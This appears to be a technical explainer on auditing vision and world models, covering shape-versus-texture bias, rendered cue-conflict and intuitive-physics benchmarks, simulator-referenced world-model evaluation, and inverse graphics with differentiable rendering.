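Larger models have come to rely more on shape. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported that its largest model matched human shape and texture bias more closely than any earlier model. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of VLMs on the original cue-conflict images. When the models chose from a list of classes, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Most scored higher than CLIP ViT-L/14, the vision encoder in many of them, which scored roughly 60%.

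Gavrikov and colleagues also pushed shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72% by changing only the prompt, with little effect on accuracy. A VLM's shape bias therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and an auditor should report both.

Doshi and colleagues measured models' use of shape without setting it against texture. They generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other, so only the arrangement distinguishes the animals. A model scores on a pair only if it names both animals correctly. Guessing among the nine possible animals would succeed about 1% of the time.

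A ViT-B/16 trained on labelled images scored 23.6%, while a SigLIP model of the same size, trained on images with text, scored 77.8%. Their accuracies on ImageNet photographs were almost the same (76.4% and 75.0%). Training on repainted images, which had greatly raised shape bias in the original study, made little or no difference to this score. It may have taught networks to ignore texture without teaching them to use overall form.

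Newer VLMs still have trouble when only an outline remains. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 VLMs on full pictures and on white silhouettes against black. On a set of 1,160 Pokémon, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 49.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 78.2% to 23.0%. For 16 open models, average accuracy on ImageNet objects fell from 41.4% to 6.2%.

Baranwal and colleagues attribute these losses to a universal dependence on texture, but some of their results don't fit that explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 27.6% on full pictures of Pokémon and 27.4% on silhouettes. On a set of thin objects, the open models lost about one point on average. A silhouette also removes colour, shading, the background and every contour inside the object, as well as texture. The researchers shrank the silhouettes to at most 200 pixels, and they acknowledge that low resolution may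 explain some errors. The losses show that these models often need more than an outline, but they don't show which of the missing cues the models needed.

### What a renderer adds

Leclerc and colleagues used 3DB to replace an object's surface while keeping everything else the same. They combined eight 3D objects, including a hammer and a teapot, with seven animal skins, such as zebra and crocodile. They rendered the 56 combinations in many poses and looked only at scenes that ResNet-18 had classified correctly with the original surface. Accuracy fell by 90–95% with every skin, and the model's answers matched the skin more often than the object.

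The pitcher was an exception, because its most common label across all the skins was "vase", an object with a similar shape. After looking through the training photographs, Leclerc and colleagues suggest that the model had to learn the shape of vases because their surfaces vary so much. In cue-conflict tests of other models, *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also finds that the balance between shape and texture varies greatly from object to object. A single shape-bias score for a whole model can hide these differences.

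Rendering deals with two of the objections to style transfer. The mesh stays the same, so the outline isn't distorted, and the skin covers only the object, not the background. However, a teapot with crocodile skin is implausible, and the cues may still be unequal because animal skins are distinctive, while a bowl or a mug often has a plain surface. Leclerc and colleagues also didn't include a neutral surface for comparison, so any unfamiliar surface might have caused some of the loss in accuracy, though that wouldn't explain why so many answers matched the skin.

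Rendering objects in plain grey could provide the missing comparison. Unlike a silhouette, a grey render keeps the shading and the contours inside the object. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026) used grey renders to study a different question, whether models associate certain shapes with qualities such as luxury. It showed 4,950 objects in matte grey from eight viewpoints, so that colour and gloss could not influence the models.

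Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, used Blender to vary material and pose separately. Each question shows a model one object and asks which of three other pictures has the same shape, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The researchers also photographed real objects they had painted, wrapped in paper or coated with materials such as sand. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For DINOv2 and CLIP, the researchers compared the models' internal features instead of asking a question.

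| | New pose | New material | Both | Both, with new background and light | Real photographs, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 96 | 85 | 82 | 85 |
| o4-mini | 93 | 98 | 91 | 88 | 90 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 84 | 93 | 79 | 75 | 70 |
| DINOv2 | 88 | 96 | 83 | 73 | 90 |
| CLIP | 79 | 91 | 67 | 55 | 78 |
| People | 98 | 98 | 98 | 97 | 100 |

For every model, changing the material lowered scores less than changing the pose. When the pose had already changed, a new material lowered o4-mini's score by another 2 points and CLIP's by another 12. On the photographs, the three VLMs scored within five points of their results on rendered images, but DINOv2 and CLIP scored much higher than they had on the renders. The real objects differed from the rendered ones, so this comparison can't show whether rendering caused the gap.

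The background again mattered in a related test with flat shapes, where it caused most of Gemini 1.5 Pro's loss in accuracy. The model matched every white shape on a black background when the shapes weren't rotated. Its accuracy fell to 85% with black shapes on textured backgrounds, and to 78% when the shapes had textures too.

These tests measure whether a model can match shapes when the surface changes, which is a different skill from naming an object. They don't deliberately include a wrong answer that shares the first object's material. An auditor could turn the task into a cue-conflict test by adding one.

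### An experiment that could decide more

A better experiment would measure preference and reliance on the same objects, with cues of known strength. It needs classes that have both a distinctive shape and a distinctive surface, such as strawberries and pineapples, and several 3D models of each. The auditor would start with four kinds of render, all with the same background and light:

| Render | Shape | Surface | Purpose |
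|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Strawberry | Strawberry | Starting accuracy |
| Shape alone | Strawberry | Matte grey | Can the model recognise the shape? |
| Surface alone | Smooth blob | Pineapple | Can the model recognise the surface? |
| Conflict | Strawberry | Pineapple | Which cue does the model follow? |

People and models would first name the single-cue renders, choosing from written labels. The auditor would measure a model's preference only on pairs where the model recognises each cue on its own. Otherwise, an answer of "pineapple" might mean only that the model can't recognise a strawberry's shape. The auditor would also subtract the rate at which the model answers "pineapple" for the grey strawberry.

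To measure reliance, the auditor would gradually fade the strawberry's surface to grey in one series of renders and deform its mesh into a blob in another. The two changes have no common unit, but the auditor can match them by how much they reduce people's accuracy. Suppose a certain amount of fading and a certain amount of deformation each reduce it by 10 points. If the same fading reduces a CNN's accuracy by 40 points and the same deformation reduces it by 15, the CNN relies on texture more than people do. The opposite pattern would support Burgert and colleagues' view.

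The deformation should come in two versions, because much of the dispute concerns local shape. One would stretch or bend the whole object but keep its small features, and the other would smooth away those features but keep the outline. An auditor can edit a mesh in either way, whereas style transfer and shuffled squares can't cleanly separate local shape from overall shape.

The conflict renders would still show implausible objects, so the auditor could repeat that test with mismatches that occur in real life, such as crocodile skin on a shoe or zebra stripes on a sofa. The auditor could also photograph real examples beside plain ones to check the rendered results.

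## Testing world models against simulated physics

A physics engine lets an auditor vary a physical law while keeping everything else in a video the same. For example, a ball can bounce off a wall in one video and pass through it in another. World models predict how a scene will change, so the auditor can check whether the impossible video departs further from a model's predictions than the possible one does. If a world model generates video in response to actions, the auditor can also run the same actions in a simulator and compare the outcomes.

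### Surprise as prediction error

Comparing possible with impossible events is a method from infant research called violation of expectation. Babies tend to look longer at an event that breaks a physical rule, and psychologists treat the longer look as a sign that the baby expected something else. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) applied the method to V-JEPA, a model that learns by predicting parts of a video from the rest. It predicts an abstract representation of the missing part instead of its pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable detail.

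The model's prediction error stands in for the baby's looking time. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, divide a video $V$ into overlapping windows of $M$ frames. The model receives the first $C$ frames of each window and predicts the rest. For the window that starts at frame $w$, the surprise is

$$\text{Surprise}_w = d\big(p(f(V_{w:w+C})),\; f'(V_{w+C:w+M})\big)$$

Here $f$ encodes the frames the model receives, $p$ predicts the encoding of the frames that follow, $f'$ encodes the frames that actually followed, and $d$ is the distance between the predicted and actual encodings. The video's surprise is the average of this distance over all windows.

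The formula has no term for physics, so a video can score high because it breaks a physical law, or because it contains fast motion, fine texture or anything else hard to predict.

### Why the videos come in fours

IntPhys 2 deals with this problem by matching its videos. Bordes and colleagues made 1,416 of them in Unreal Engine to test four principles: hidden objects continue to exist (permanence), objects keep their form (immutability), they move along unbroken paths (continuity), and they don't pass through each other (solidity). Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick obstacle on it:

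| | Ball changes course | Ball rolls straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Possible | Impossible |
| No obstacle | Impossible | Possible |

Suppose a model ignores physics but finds changes of course hard to predict. Its surprise is higher for the change of course in both rows, so it is wrong about the first row and right about the second, and scores 50%. The same happens with any cue that belongs to the motion alone or to the obstacle alone. If surprise $s$ is the sum of one part for the motion and one part for the obstacle, then

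$$\big[s(\text{obstacle, straight}) + s(\text{none, turn})\big] - \big[s(\text{obstacle, turn}) + s(\text{none, straight})\big] = 0$$

Only an interaction between obstacle and motion can make the impossible videos more surprising overall, and solidity is an interaction of that sort.

The matching doesn't remove visual oddities that appear only in the impossible combination, such as a ball half inside a brick. IntPhys 2 reduces this risk by using only scenes with occlusion, where an object or camera movement hides part of the action.

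### A score that did not carry over

The original IntPhys benchmark also grouped its videos in fours, but its scenes were much simpler. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on both benchmarks, where guessing would score 50%. The answers for the held-out videos are not public.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.30 | 53.75 | 54.65 |
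| V-JEPA 2 | 87.22 | 57.51 | 56.40 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.42 | 49.41 | 48.84 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.40 | 53.75 | 53.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.39 | 55.63 | 56.10 |
| People | – | 96.44 | 92.44 |

The first four models only had to compare the two videos in a pair, while people judged each video by itself, which is harder. The main set has 506 pairs, so a model that guessed would often score up to four points above or below 50%. Bordes and colleagues also reported each model's best result from a range of settings, which pushes scores up. V-JEPA's 53.75% therefore can't be distinguished from guessing.

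One explanation is that V-JEPA used a shortcut on the older benchmark. It trained on natural videos, so it can't have learned quirks of IntPhys, and the groups of four rule out the simplest cues. But natural videos could have taught it a narrow rule, for example that whatever was visible a moment ago is still there. That might be enough for brief occlusions in plain scenes. Such a rule is part of object permanence, so whether it counts as a shortcut depends on how much the auditor thinks the task requires.

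Bordes and colleagues emphasize memory more, because objects stay hidden for longer in IntPhys 2. V-JEPA did best with windows of 16 frames at six frames a second. These windows cover less than three seconds, which they say is too short to solve most of the benchmark. They also plotted the model's surprise through one scene using a longer window. Surprise rose when a ball entered and sped up, but at the point when the hidden ball should have reappeared, surprise was no higher in the impossible videos than in the possible ones. Detecting the violation would have required information from almost 200 frames earlier.

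Memory is probably not the whole explanation, though. V-JEPA 2 did best with 48-frame windows, which cover eight seconds of a ten-second video, but still scored only 57.51%. The model may have used those frames poorly. Visual complexity and camera movement explain even less of the poor performance. V-JEPA scored 52.00% on the easiest scenes and 57.42% on the hardest, and both versions did better with a moving camera than with a fixed one.

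An auditor could test the memory explanation by rendering the old scenes with progressively longer occlusions, starting at half a second, one second and two seconds. If accuracy began near 98% and fell as the occlusions lengthened, memory would be the likely cause. The auditor could also add short occlusions to the new scenes. Low accuracy there would suggest that the old score depended on something specific to the old scenes.

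### Later scores

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested whether the training videos were the problem. They trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. Three other models scored 52% to 54%, including V-JEPA 2, which had trained on more than a million hours of video. The surprise curves for possible and impossible videos were so similar that noise could easily determine which had the higher average.

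Researchers in 2026 have mostly trained a small classifier on a model's internal features instead of measuring its surprise. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), such classifiers scored roughly 55% to 68% on the four principles, whether the features came from video generators or models like V-JEPA 2. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) reports 57.9% for a large V-JEPA 2, 49.2% for a large VideoMAE2, and 50.0% for simple statistics of colour and movement.

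All these scores are far below people's. They are also not directly comparable with surprise scores, because the classifier learns from labelled examples and may pick up information that the model's own predictions don't use.

### When surprise follows the motion

Hristov and colleagues also found a case in which surprise depended on how an object moved, not on whether the movement was physically possible. They used Kubric, a tool for simulating and rendering scenes, to show a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. The sphere then either stopped at the height of the platform, which is possible only if the platform is there, or kept falling, which is possible only through the opening.

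V-JEPA 2 received the first 12 of 48 frames. The two continuations share those frames, so the model made one prediction for each setting, and the test measured which continuation was closer to that prediction. Across 256 versions of the scene, the continuation in which the sphere fell was closer on average in both settings. Surprise was therefore higher for the impossible event when the sphere was over the opening, but higher for the possible event when it was on the platform.

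Hristov and colleagues then set a single threshold above which a video counted as impossible. Accuracy was 80.7% over the opening and 27.1% on the platform. The average, 53.9%, resembles an IntPhys 2 score, but this model was responding consistently to the wrong thing rather than guessing. An auditor who gets a score near 50% on matched videos should therefore split it by type of motion before concluding that the model's surprise is random. The test used one simple kind of scene, and the platform and the opening also differ in their shadows and in what they hide.

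Appearance can also affect surprise. In clips from Physion++, a set of rendered physical interactions, repeating a single frame throughout a clip raised V-JEPA 2's average error, while shifting the colours throughout lowered it. A high error is therefore weak evidence of a physical violation unless the auditor also knows how the model responds to harmless changes.

In some of the simulated runs in *LeWorldModel* (2026), an object jumps to a random position, which is physically impossible. In others, used as a control, it suddenly changes colour. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) divided the model's surprise at the jump by its surprise at the colour change, using 100 matched events for each task. In a navigation task with two rooms, the ratio was 1.3 for LeWorldModel and 7.5 for a new model, Fork-JEPA. LeWorldModel's surprise at the colour change was nearly as large as its surprise at the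 jump, so a test using only the jump might have overstated its grasp of continuity. The ratio also depends on how far the object jumps and how different the new colour is, so it is better for comparing models than for judging one alone.

### Measuring surprise where the violation is visible

Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, object that averaging over the whole picture can hide the violation or replace it with something irrelevant. V-JEPA divides each pair of frames into a grid of 196 patches and makes a prediction for every patch. For a set of patches $A$, the difference in surprise between the impossible and the possible video is

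$$S_A = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A}\big(e_i^{\text{impossible}} - e_i^{\text{possible}}\big)$$

where $e_i$ is the prediction error at patch $i$. The usual global score includes every patch. The localised score includes only the patches where the two videos visibly differ because of the violation. To find these, Xu and Cai compare outlines of the relevant object in the two videos, starting from the first frame in which the outlines differ.

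Suppose the violation covers four of 196 patches. In the impossible video, the error is 0.50 higher in those four patches and 0.02 lower in the other 192. The localised score is 0.50, but the global score is about −0.01, so the model fails the global test. Background noise can also let a model pass the global test when it responds wrongly at the violation.

Both kinds of disagreement occurred. Xu and Cai tested an early version of a V-JEPA model trained on infants' head-camera video, using 150 pairs from an older benchmark, Physical Concepts. The global and localised scores disagreed on 43 pairs (28.7%). This is weak evidence about capable models, because the early version was right on only 66 pairs by the global score and 71 by the localised score, while guessing would get about 75 right.

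The results for better models are more useful. On the continuity videos, the V-JEPA that Su and colleagues trained fell from about 80% with the global score to 54% with the localised one. A larger V-JEPA, trained on about two million videos, rose from roughly 68% to 73% with the same change in scoring. This suggests that the first model's apparent success, unlike the second's, came largely from something other than the violation.

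Measuring error only in the violation region removes the effect of the background, but not the effect of how difficult the motion is to predict. In one pair of videos from the original IntPhys, three models had a higher error in that region for the possible video than for the impossible one. Xu and Cai suggest this happened because an object was moving there in the possible video but was absent from the impossible one. Matching videos in fours would balance such differences, so it works best combined with localising. Xu and Cai report scores only for the older benchmarks, but *PhysTrace* (2026) marks when each violation occurs in the impossible videos of IntPhys 2, which is part of the information a localised test on that benchmark would need.

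### The same actions in Unity and in a world model

Measuring a model's surprise requires access to its predictions, but many interactive world models output only video. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked 163 papers that present world models and found that only six offered a way to query object states or physical parameters while the model runs. An auditor therefore usually has to work out objects' speeds and positions from the video.

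*WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests world models using a simulator as the reference. The researchers work at UC San Diego and at Unity, which makes the game engine they used. They built nine scenes in Unity and planned sequences of actions for each, such as pushing a ball or steering a car. A small adapter translated each sequence into the controls each world model accepts. Unity and the world model then started from the same picture and carried out the same actions. Unity also recorded the true position, speed and mass of the objects.

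Hu and colleagues tested six systems, including Google's Project Genie, though each system took only the tests that its controls allowed. One set of scores separates following an action from getting its consequences right. Software estimates how far each pixel moves between frames. The cosine between the average generated motion and the commanded motion is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. A second score compares the generated motion $g$ with the motion $r$ in Unity's video at each moving pixel:

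$$\frac{\lVert r - g \rVert}{\lVert r \rVert + 1}$$

If a point should move nine pixels to the right but moves only five, the direction is perfect and the error is 0.4. In a scene with a rolling mirrored ball, Project Genie and LingBot-World scored 0.98 and 1.00 for direction but had errors of 0.77 and 0.49. Both followed the command, but the scene then developed differently from Unity's. In another scene, Project Genie scored −0.33 for direction, so it had failed to follow the command before physics became relevant.

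For billiards, Hu and colleagues tracked the balls and used the masses from Unity to calculate momentum ($mv$) and kinetic energy ($\tfrac12 mv^2$). Project Genie's ball finished 0.83 metres from the correct place, and Matrix-Game 2.0's finished 0.45 metres from it. The researchers call this close tracking, although 0.83 metres is more than a quarter of the length of a full-size carom table. Errors in momentum and energy averaged 26.8% and 23.3%, compared with 4.9% when the researchers ran the same measurement on Unity's video.

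The domino scene tests a chain of events in which a ball rolls into a structure of pillars and a roof, the structure topples, and a row of dominoes falls. A vision-language model answers questions about each stage of the video, and a run passes only if every answer is correct. Project Genie, the only world model in this test, passed 3 of 15 runs. Unity's videos, judged by the same vision-language model, passed 13 of 15.

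Project Genie did much better on separate questions about cause and effect within single stages, getting 90% right compared with 100% for Unity. Hu and colleagues conclude that plausible steps don't guarantee a correct chain. Part of the gap is expected, however, because errors compound over a run. If a run depended on eight questions, each with an independent 90% chance of a correct answer, only 43% of runs would pass. That would still be six or seven runs in 15, about twice as many as Project Genie managed.

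Measures of visual similarity missed some of these problems. In a test with a sealed bottle of liquid, HY-WorldPlay's video scored as much more similar to Unity's than Project Genie's did. But HY-WorldPlay had drawn the bottle at about half the correct size, and the score mostly reflected the well-matched background.

### Errors in the measuring tools

The tools that measure these videos are also vision models, so they make errors and may rely on shortcuts too. Hu and colleagues checked them more carefully than most. In the domino scene, the tracking software found the relevant objects in at least 98.6% of cases on Unity's video, with positions at most 7.2 pixels off. The judge's answers matched the answer key 88.4% of the time, about as often as people's did (89.5%). Errors this size are unlikely to explain a gap of ten runs in 15, especially since the same judge scored Unity's videos.

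Some of the other measurements are much weaker. In the bottle test, the software's outline matched the inside of the bottle almost perfectly, but only 44–50% of the outlined area was liquid. The rest was glass, reflections and background. In a garden scene, Unity's own video produced depth errors comparable to those of the world models, so these scores can't rank the models.

Unity's clean video is also the easy case for measurement. WMEval relies on the detector GroundingDINO, which often detected nothing in the simple graphics that Chen and colleagues tested, so good performance on one kind of image doesn't guarantee it on another. Generated video can be much stranger than simple graphics. Across the bottle clips, the tracked object's apparent area ranged from about half the correct value to 16 times it. Hu and colleagues judged 15 of 40 clips unfit for measurement.

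Dropping such clips biases the average, because the worst videos are often the hardest to measure. If a model turns the bottle into a smear, the clip is excluded and doesn't lower the model's average, even though a clip with the liquid tilted slightly wrong would get a bad score. An auditor should report the number of unmeasurable clips beside the average, as Hu and colleagues do, or count them as failures.

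### Changing the prompt without a simulator

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests video generators without a simulated reference. Its 319 tests start from real frames of street traffic or a robot arm. Each test has two prompts that describe the same scene but differ in one physical detail. In one test, a van drives alongside the car carrying the camera, which then either accelerates hard or brakes hard. Neither prompt includes the result, so the model has to predict which vehicle ends up ahead.

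A vision-language model judges each pair of videos on four questions: whether the two actions differ as the prompts require, whether the videos diverge in a physically plausible way, whether the backgrounds match, and whether the outcomes differ in the right direction. The main score is the average of the four pass rates. The table shows five of the nine models.

| Model | Actions | Physics | Background | Outcome | Average |
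|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 49.2 | 42.6 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 51.7 |
| Veo 3.1 | 48.0 | 40.1 | 70.5 | 44.8 | 50.9 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 41.7 | 28.8 | 64.9 | 32.0 | 41.8 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 25.1 | 18.8 | 73.0 | 14.7 | 32.9 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 20.4 | 12.2 | 64.9 | 10.7 | 27.0 |

The average overstates how well weak models perform. A generator that produced the same video for both prompts would pass every check on the background and fail all the others, for an average of 25%. HunyuanVideo's average is only slightly higher, at 27.0%. The outcome column better indicates whether a model responds to the difference between the prompts.

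Cai and colleagues emphasise pairs in which each video looks fine alone but the two don't differ as they should. HunyuanVideo, for instance, passed 64.4% of the physics checks on single videos but only 12.2% of those on pairs. But most failed pairs contain at least one video with a fault that an auditor could find without the comparison. In the 314 cases where both videos passed every individual check, the outcome was wrong only 8.3% of the time.

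Success varied with the physical detail that changed. On average, the models got the outcome right for 40.4% of changes in force, 30.9% of changes in where an action was applied, 14.2% of changes in surface friction, and 7.4% of changes in an object's mass. Cai and colleagues suggest that models respond more to changes with prominent visible effects than to changes in hidden properties, since friction is arguably no harder to simulate than force.

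That is plausible, but a small effect is also harder for the judge to notice. Without a simulator, nobody knows how far the car should have skidded. The judge agreed with people on 82.3% of decisions, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (84.0%), but this average may hide lower agreement on subtle changes. An auditor with a physics engine could choose a change in friction and a change in force that each move the car's final position by two metres. If models still did worse on friction, the size of the visible effect would not explain the difference.

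The test also lacks a control for random variation between videos. Each model made one video per prompt, but a generator usually produces different videos even from the same prompt. Running the same prompt twice would show how often the judge reports a difference in outcome that the wording did not cause.

### What each test can attribute to a shortcut

As with the cows on sand, a low score alone isn't enough to identify a shortcut. The test must also show that the model follows a particular cue when that cue conflicts with the physics. The falling sphere test shows this, because the prediction was closer to continued falling whether or not a platform was in the way. The design of IntPhys 2 could reveal a shortcut too, but its overall accuracy can't, because a model that follows motion and a model that guesses both score 50%.

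WMEval measures how far a video departs from the reference but does not identify the cause, though the domino results suggest one. The domino test had five runs each of a ball hitting the structure in the standard way, grazing it and striking it directly. Project Genie succeeded in three runs, all of them standard. It may have learned how such collapses usually look and produced the usual one whatever the ball did. Hu and colleagues gave each kind of run its own questions, so an auditor could test this by judging the failed grazing runs with the questions for the standard collapse. If those runs passed, the model would be producing the usual collapse even when the ball should only graze the structure.

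*What-If World* can show that a model ignores a named variable, such as friction, but not what the model uses instead, because the starting frame comes from a real scene that the auditor can't change. But because the frames are real, an unfamiliar rendering style can't explain the failures.

### When the reference is only an approximation

Game engines simplify physics to run quickly. This matters little for IntPhys 2, since a ball passing through a brick would be impossible under more accurate physics too. It matters more when the auditor compares a model's predictions with the engine's exact positions and energies. A world model that learned from real video might predict a collision more accurately than the engine and lose points for it.

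Hu and colleagues state some of these limits. Their bottle uses a formula instead of a fluid simulation to tilt and wobble the liquid's surface according to how the bottle accelerates, so a good score indicates agreement with that formula and is not evidence about pouring or splashing. For billiards, they replaced Unity's standard physics with a custom engine that gives the same result every time, which makes the comparison cleaner but doesn't make the reference more realistic.

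Even with perfect physics, the test would have another problem, because the first picture doesn't show how heavy the ball is, how slippery the floor is or how firmly the pillars stand. Unity uses one value for each, but the world model has to predict the video without those values. If a grazing ball would topple a light pillar but not a heavy one, a video of either outcome could be correct, but only one would match the reference. Collisions make this worse, because a small difference at the first impact grows with each later one.

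An auditor can allow for uncertainty about mass and friction by running the simulator many times with different plausible values, and counting a generated video as wrong only if it falls outside the range of results. Suppose the ball comes to rest between 1.2 and 2.0 metres away in 95% of those runs. A world model that stops it at 1.9 metres would pass even if the original reference was 1.4, while one that stops it at 3 metres would fail. Running the same scenes in a second physics engine would widen the range wherever the two engines disagree.

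## Recovering scene variables from photographs and from world models

Inverse graphics reverses rendering by recovering a scene description from an image. An auditor could use it to estimate the scene behind a photograph, change one variable and render the result. A world model trained only on observations may or may not hold variables such as an object's position in a form that an auditor can read and set.

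### Inverting a renderer

Many scenes can produce nearly the same photograph $x$, so researchers often treat inverse graphics as inference. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a scene $z$ given the photograph is

$$p(z \mid x) \propto p(x \mid R(z))\,p(z)$$

The term $p(x \mid R(z))$ is high when the render $R(z)$ looks like the photograph, with some allowance for noise and the renderer's flaws. The prior, $p(z)$, is how plausible the scene was before anyone looked at the photograph.

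For an audit, $z$ again consists of the factor under test and everything else, $u$. The auditor infers $u$ from the photograph, sets the factor to a new value $a$, and renders. The probability that the model would then have answered $y$ is

$$P(y_a \mid x) = \sum_u P(u \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(R(a,u)) = y\big]$$

where the last term is 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 if not. With a scene the auditor built, only one $u$ is possible and the sum has a single term.

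The idea goes back at least to Larry Roberts's 1963 thesis on scenes made of simple blocks. Half a century later, *Picture*, by Kulkarni, Kohli and colleagues, presented a programming language for this kind of inference. The user writes a short program that generates random scenes. The program for faces draws 99 random numbers for the shape and 99 for the texture of each of four parts (nose, eyes, lips and outline), adds a random camera and light, and renders the face. Given a picture of a real face, the software changes some of these numbers, renders again, and accepts or rejects the change depending largely on how well the new render matches. It can compare outlines or neural-network features as well as pixels, so the renders don't have to look photographic. After inferring a face, the researchers rendered it again in new poses and under new light.

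Searching like this is slow. Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*, trained one network to turn an image into a code of 200 numbers and another to turn the code back into an image. They wanted one number to represent the face's horizontal angle, one its vertical angle and one the direction of the light, with the other 197 covering everything else. To get this, they used batches of 20 rendered faces in which only one of these properties changed. When the horizontal angle changed, for example, the training procedure replaced the other 199 numbers with their averages over the batch, so the number for the horizontal angle had to account for every difference between the images.

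Changing that number turned the face. But the second network is a learned generator, so the rest of the face may change too. The number also didn't match the scene parameter perfectly, since it jumped where the face looks straight ahead.

### Language models that write scenes

Recent systems have a vision-language model write the scene as a program for the 3D software Blender. In *Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent via Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning*, Yin, Ge and colleagues (2026) let the model write code, render the scene, inspect it from several cameras and revise the code. For example, after trying a basketball at heights of 0.8 and 0.7, the model settled on 0.75, where the ball no longer intersected the table. Compared with writing the code in one go, this loop raised scores by 35% on BlenderGym, an existing benchmark, and by 125% on the researchers' own set of 27 tasks.

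*Thinking in Blender* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reconstruct a scene from a single image in stages. Claude Opus 4.7 lists the objects in the image, builds a rough scene from simple shapes, and then refines the geometry, materials, layout and lighting, in that order. At each stage, the same model also compares the render with the image and lists what to fix. He, Luo and colleagues found that working in stages made the reconstructions substantially more faithful than trying to fix everything at once, when an error in one factor can hide a correction to another.

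These programs suit an audit better than a learned code, because each object, material and lamp has a name and its own settings. An auditor should first run the vision model on the unedited reconstruction. If the model's answer differs from its answer on the photograph, the reconstruction has lost or added something that affects the model's output, and results from edited versions are weak evidence of which cues the model used in the photograph.

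### Dark paint or dim light

A reconstruction can match the photograph and still be wrong. The brightness of a matt wall is roughly the share of light it reflects multiplied by the light that reaches it. A wall that reflects 20% of 1,000 units of light has a brightness of 200, and so does a wall that reflects 80% of 250 units. The wall's pixels are the same in both cases, but the two scenes respond differently to some changes:

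| Change to the scene | Dark wall, bright light | Pale wall, dim light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| Halve the light | 100 | 100 |
| Add a lamp that gives 250 units | 250 | 400 |
| Repaint the wall to reflect 50% | 500 | 125 |

The ambiguity doesn't matter if the auditor halves the light, but it does if the auditor repaints the wall. The wall then becomes much brighter in one scene and darker in the other, so a model that fails on bright walls would fail on only one of the two counterfactual images.

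*Picture* describes the general problem. Paint and light may be unrelated beforehand, but the photograph links them, because the brighter the light, the less pale the paint has to be to explain how the wall looks. Other evidence in the photograph can help, such as a sheet of white paper or a visible lamp. Without it, the answer depends on the prior. If the prior comes from photographs in which office walls are usually white, it will favour pale paint, and the counterfactual will then depend on the sort of learned association that the audit was supposed to test.

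One remedy is to draw many scenes from $p(z \mid x)$, make the same change in each, and report how often the model's answer changes. If it changes in 60% of the scenes, and those are the ones with pale walls, the auditor learns that the result depends on wall color and needs better evidence of what color the walls are.

The newer systems don't offer this directly. The one by He and colleagues starts from four rough scenes but keeps only the best, and it finalizes the materials before adjusting the lighting. If it mistakes a dim white wall for a grey one, the lighting stage can only compensate with stronger light. Their scores measure how closely the render resembles the original image, so they wouldn't reveal this mistake. Running the system many times would give some idea of the alternatives, but the results would not be proper samples from $p(z \mid x)$.

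Changes that reveal parts of the scene that the photograph doesn't show are even riskier. A photograph of a mug taken from the left contains no direct evidence about its right side, so if the auditor turns the mug, that side comes entirely from the prior.

### Gradients through a renderer

A differentiable renderer computes, along with the image, how each pixel would change if a scene parameter changed slightly. The chain rule then gives the effect of every scene parameter on any quantity $\ell$ computed from the image:

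$$\nabla_z\,\ell = \left[\frac{\partial R}{\partial z}\right]^{\top} \nabla_x\,\ell$$

If $\ell$ is the mismatch between the render and a photograph, repeatedly stepping against its gradient fits the scene to the photograph. Stepping along the gradient of a classifier's loss instead makes the scene harder for the classifier to label correctly.

Ordinary differentiation misses the abrupt change in colour at a point in the image when an object's edge crosses it. Redner, the renderer that Jain and colleagues used, accounts for this by taking extra samples along edges. Gradients also measure only the effect of small changes. If the rendered car doesn't overlap the car in the photograph, shifting it slightly may not improve the match, and the fit gets stuck. Yin and colleagues give this as a reason to use a language model, which can detect that the car belongs on the other side of the street.

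Jain and colleagues used the gradients to find failures. They looked for the smallest change $\pi$ to a scene that changes the answer of a model $f$:

$$\min_\pi\; \nu(\pi) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(R(z+\pi)) \neq f(R(z))$$

where $\nu$ measures the size of the change. They call the result a semantic counterexample. Most earlier attacks on vision models altered pixels directly, often in ways no camera would record, whereas here the search can only produce images that the renderer can draw from a changed scene. Any existing attack works once it follows the gradient back to the scene parameters instead of stopping at the pixels.

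They adapted three attacks to use against VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to recognise 12 classes of rendered object. For comparison, they rotated the objects without gradients, either at random or with Halton sampling, which spreads values evenly over a range.

| How the scenes were changed | VGG-16 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No change | 98.6 |
| Random rotation, up to 17° | 83.0 |
| Halton rotation, up to 17° | 75.7 |
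| Gradient search (three attacks) | 65.7, 52.9 and 48.5 |
| Random rotation, up to 43° | 58.2 |
| Halton rotation, up to 43° | 27.4 |

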